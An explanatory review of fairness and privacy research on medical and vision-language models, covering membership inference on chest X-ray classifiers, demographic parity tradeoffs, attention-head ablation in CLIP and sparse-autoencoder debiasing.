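Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data was a patient at a psychiatric clinic. The attack works because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones.

Askari and Golnari trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 classifiers. For each X-ray, they measured how strongly each classifier favoured the correct labels. They then calculated

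θ = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of this score among classifiers trained on the X-ray, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for classifiers not trained on it. Φ converts the result to a probability under a bell curve. θ is the chance that a classifier trained on the X-ray scores it higher than one that was not, so 0.5 means the attacker learns nothing. If the averages are 3 and 2 and both standard deviations are 1, θ is 0.76.

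They also combined the evidence from all patients into a single AUROC for the attack.

| Classifier | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| BiomedCLIP, neural network | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.694 | 0.695 |
| RAD-DINO, neural network | 0.907 | 0.913 |

Erasing demographic information made no useful difference. Patients whose age, sex or race was easiest to read from their embeddings were also no more exposed than others. In all 72 tests on CheXpert, the correlation between readability and exposure was close enough to zero to rule out a meaningful link. In some tests on the NIH data, patients whose age was easier to read were slightly less exposed.

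The length of training mattered far more. A neural network trained on RAD-DINO embeddings for five passes through the data gave the attacker an AUROC of 0.694. After 30 passes, the attacker's AUROC was 0.907, although diagnosis was no better (0.770 in both cases). Smaller networks leaked less, but the smallest was also much worse at diagnosis. Patients with many findings, rare findings or few similar patients in the data were more exposed, though these features explained only a small part of the differences in exposure. Using a linear classifier or stopping training earlier would therefore protect against this attack better than erasing demographics would.

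Privacy can also mean keeping the attribute itself secret, and erasure did poorly at that too. A nonlinear probe still predicted sex from the erased RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994.

### Identical representations force errors

If a classifier's representation contains no information about people's group, the classifier must flag the same share of people in each group, as in the earlier example of happy tweets. This property is called demographic parity, and Parikh and colleagues point out that it is a problem when a disease is more common in one group than in another.

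Suppose a disease affects 30% of group A and 10% of group B, and a model flags 20% of each. Among 100 people in each group, the best it can do is this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 30 | 10 |
| Flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Missed cases | at least 10 of 30 (33%) | possibly none |
| Healthy people flagged | possibly none | at least 10 of 90 (11%) |

Flagging more or fewer people only moves the errors. If the model flags 30% of each group, it could find every case in A but must flag at least 20 of the 90 healthy people in B. If it flags 10%, it could be perfect in B but must miss at least 20 of the 30 cases in A. In general,

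e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

where e is the share of people in each group whom the model classifies wrongly and π is the share who are ill. In the example, the two error rates must add up to at least 20%.

A less demanding goal is for the representation to have the same distribution in both groups among ill people, and likewise among healthy people. TC-LEACE has a similar aim. The model can then have equal error rates. For example, if it found 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people in each group, it would flag 30.5% of A and 13.5% of B, which reflects the real difference in illness. But 89% of the people it flagged in A would be ill, compared with 67% in B, so a doctor would have to interpret a positive result differently for each group. The method can also hide real differences among ill people. If the disease tends to be more severe in one group, matching the groups means giving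 the same representation to patients whose disease differs in severity.

This analysis also helps explain why a model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another. If the share of ill people in one group changes, representations that matched overall will no longer match, even if the disease looks the same. Representations that matched separately among ill people and among healthy people will still match. Parikh and colleagues confirmed this by training models on groups with equal rates of illness and testing them on groups with increasingly different rates. The gap in positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with overall matching, while the gap in error rates went from 0.05 to 0.03 with separate matching.

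### Partial removal worked better on X-rays

Parikh and colleagues ran their main experiments on five datasets of personal records and two diagnoses from CheXpert, edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They widened the differences between groups by deleting half of the positive cases in the group that had fewer. They then used networks called normalizing flows to reshape the representations until the groups matched.

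The harm was clearest in Dutch census data, where the model predicted whether someone had a high-level occupation. Matching men and women overall reduced the gap in positive predictions from 0.30 to 0.01, but it widened the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. Even without the deletions, the error-rate gap was 0.27 after matching. Matching by outcome instead gave a gap of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.89. Matching men and women overall widened the error-rate gap in four of the five datasets of records.

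The X-ray results are more favourable to removal. In the table, a strength near 1 means training puts almost all the weight on matching men and women and very little on the diagnosis. The last column shows how much the gap between predicted risk and the actual rate of edema differs between the sexes.

| Matching | Strength | Error gap, edema | Error gap, cardiomegaly | Risk gap, edema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
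| None | – | 0.102 | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| Overall | 0.50 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Overall | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.101 |
| By diagnosis | 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.046 |
| By diagnosis | 0.95 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.072 |

Moderate overall matching produced the smallest error gap for cardiomegaly and nearly the smallest for edema. Stronger matching made the gap larger again, but still smaller than with no matching. Diagnostic AUROC fell by only about 0.01. Edema prevalence differed by about 10 points between the test groups, compared with more than 40 points for high-level occupations in the Dutch training data, so the conflict was milder. Sex also remained partly decodable, with an AUROC of about 0.62 for edema at the highest strength. Every form of matching made the risk estimates less equal between the sexes. With strong overall matching, the model overestimated women's risk of edema by about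 7 points and underestimated men's by about 3.

Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier methods improved fairness because they failed to remove the attribute. When they used adversarial training on the X-rays, probes could still predict sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, yet the error gap was only 0.03 to 0.04. The network may have relied less on sex while still encoding it. Methods that did hide sex could worsen diagnosis. In an exploratory test on edema, Obliviator left probes unable to predict sex better than chance, but diagnostic AUROC fell from 0.84 to about 0.75.

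This would also fit the 2024 results, in which adversarial training did well at new hospitals, and Askari and Golnari's finding that their erasure method left nonlinear traces. But nobody has isolated what adversarial training changes inside the network, and Parikh and colleagues do not determine why some methods fail to remove the attribute.

### Switching off gender-related parts of CLIP

Editing a few of a model's components can show more precisely where it uses an attribute. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) had a version of CLIP sort 25,416 photographs of people into 42 occupations. The model labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors.

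The image encoder has 384 attention heads. The team compared each head's output with CLIP's embeddings of occupation names and phrases such as "feminine face". They picked four heads in the last three layers and replaced each one's output with its average over all the photographs, so that each head contributed the same thing to every image.

| Heads replaced | Accuracy | Link between gender and prediction (Cramér's V) |
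|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four gender-related heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads from the same layers | 64.16% | 0.381 |

The overall effect was small, and the comparison with random heads slightly favours the selected heads, because the team tried many selection thresholds and kept the one that gave the lowest bias on these same photographs. The effect on doctors is harder to attribute to luck. The share of female doctors whom CLIP labelled correctly rose from 13% to 30%, and a single head in the last layer accounted for most of the reduction in bias.

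Accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors but fell by 5.4 points for nurses, because CLIP now misclassified more nurses as doctors. Yasser and colleagues describe this as moving bias from one occupation to another. They do not report separate results for male and female nurses after the edit, so it is unclear whether the gender gap among nurses grew or the model became worse at recognising nurses overall. Either way, CLIP had been using gender to predict occupation, and removing that information changed which mistakes it made.

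The same method mostly failed for age. Replacing three age-related heads lowered Cramér's V only from 0.224 to 0.222. CLIP recognised 45% of older security guards, compared with 89% of young ones, and replacing the heads did not improve its recognition of the older guards, though the data included only 29 of them. Age may be spread over many heads, or the method may be poor at finding it. An attribute spread over many heads can still lie along a few directions in the final embedding, so LEACE could work where replacing heads does not.

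### Sparse autoencoders and image search

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, looked for smaller units than attention heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of faces without demographic labels, then used labels to find units that were active for at least 90% of the images of one group but less than 90% of those of every other group. They switched off the strongest such unit for each group and blended the rebuilt representation with the original.

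The edit was tested on image search. If the collection is balanced, a search for a neutral phrase such as "a photo of a CEO" should not return mostly men. For occupation searches, a measure of skew in the top 1,000 results fell from 33.5 to 21.5 after an edit to the image encoder and to 16.2 after an edit to the text encoder.

However, a control for the image encoder suggests that switching off the gender units contributed little to the improvement in gender skew. With the same blend, gender skew was 13.9 with gender units switched off and 14.1 with random units switched off. Most of the improvement must have come from passing the representation through the autoencoder. The choice of units mattered more for age and race. Age skew was 83.2 with age units switched off and 95.8 with random units switched off, while race skew was 55.8 with race units switched off and 61.0 with random units switched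 off.

Using only the rebuilt representation reduced gender skew further, but accuracy at recognising ten easy types of object fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. A search that has lost much of the meaning of images will return faces almost at random, so its results will be roughly balanced if the collection is balanced. The blend that An and colleagues recommend keeps accuracy at 97.5%.

Before LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, was edited, its answers differed significantly between pictures of men and women on 62% of questions. The edit reduced this to 50% without lowering the model's score on a general test. An edit to a similar model, InternVL2, reduced such differences by 40% to 50% but lowered its general performance somewhat.

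### When removal helps and when it hurts

Equal representation can be the goal in image search. No particular set of faces is the correct result for "CEO", so a developer may reasonably want to show men and women equally often, and removing gender information helps with searches that don't specify gender. In medical diagnosis, where each patient's result can be right or wrong, equal rates of positive results across groups are wrong if one group is ill more often.

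In diagnosis, removing demographic information is most promising when the groups have similar rates of illness, or when the link between group and illness comes only from how the training data was collected, for example because a hospital scanned mostly the sickest of its older patients. Removal is also more likely to help when a model encodes an attribute far more strongly than the task requires, as the ordinary X-ray networks did with sex, and when the developer reduces the encoding rather than trying to eliminate it.

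Removing a demographic attribute is likely to do harm when the attribute is real evidence about the disease. Sex is an extreme example for breast cancer, which is far more common in women than in men. Where disease rates differ between groups, Parikh and colleagues recommend matching the groups by diagnosis, or leaving the representation alone and adjusting the cut-off at which the model flags someone. Both methods depend on accurate diagnoses in the data. If doctors have missed many cases in one group, the disease will look rarer there than it is, and error rates that are equal on the records may not be equal for patients.
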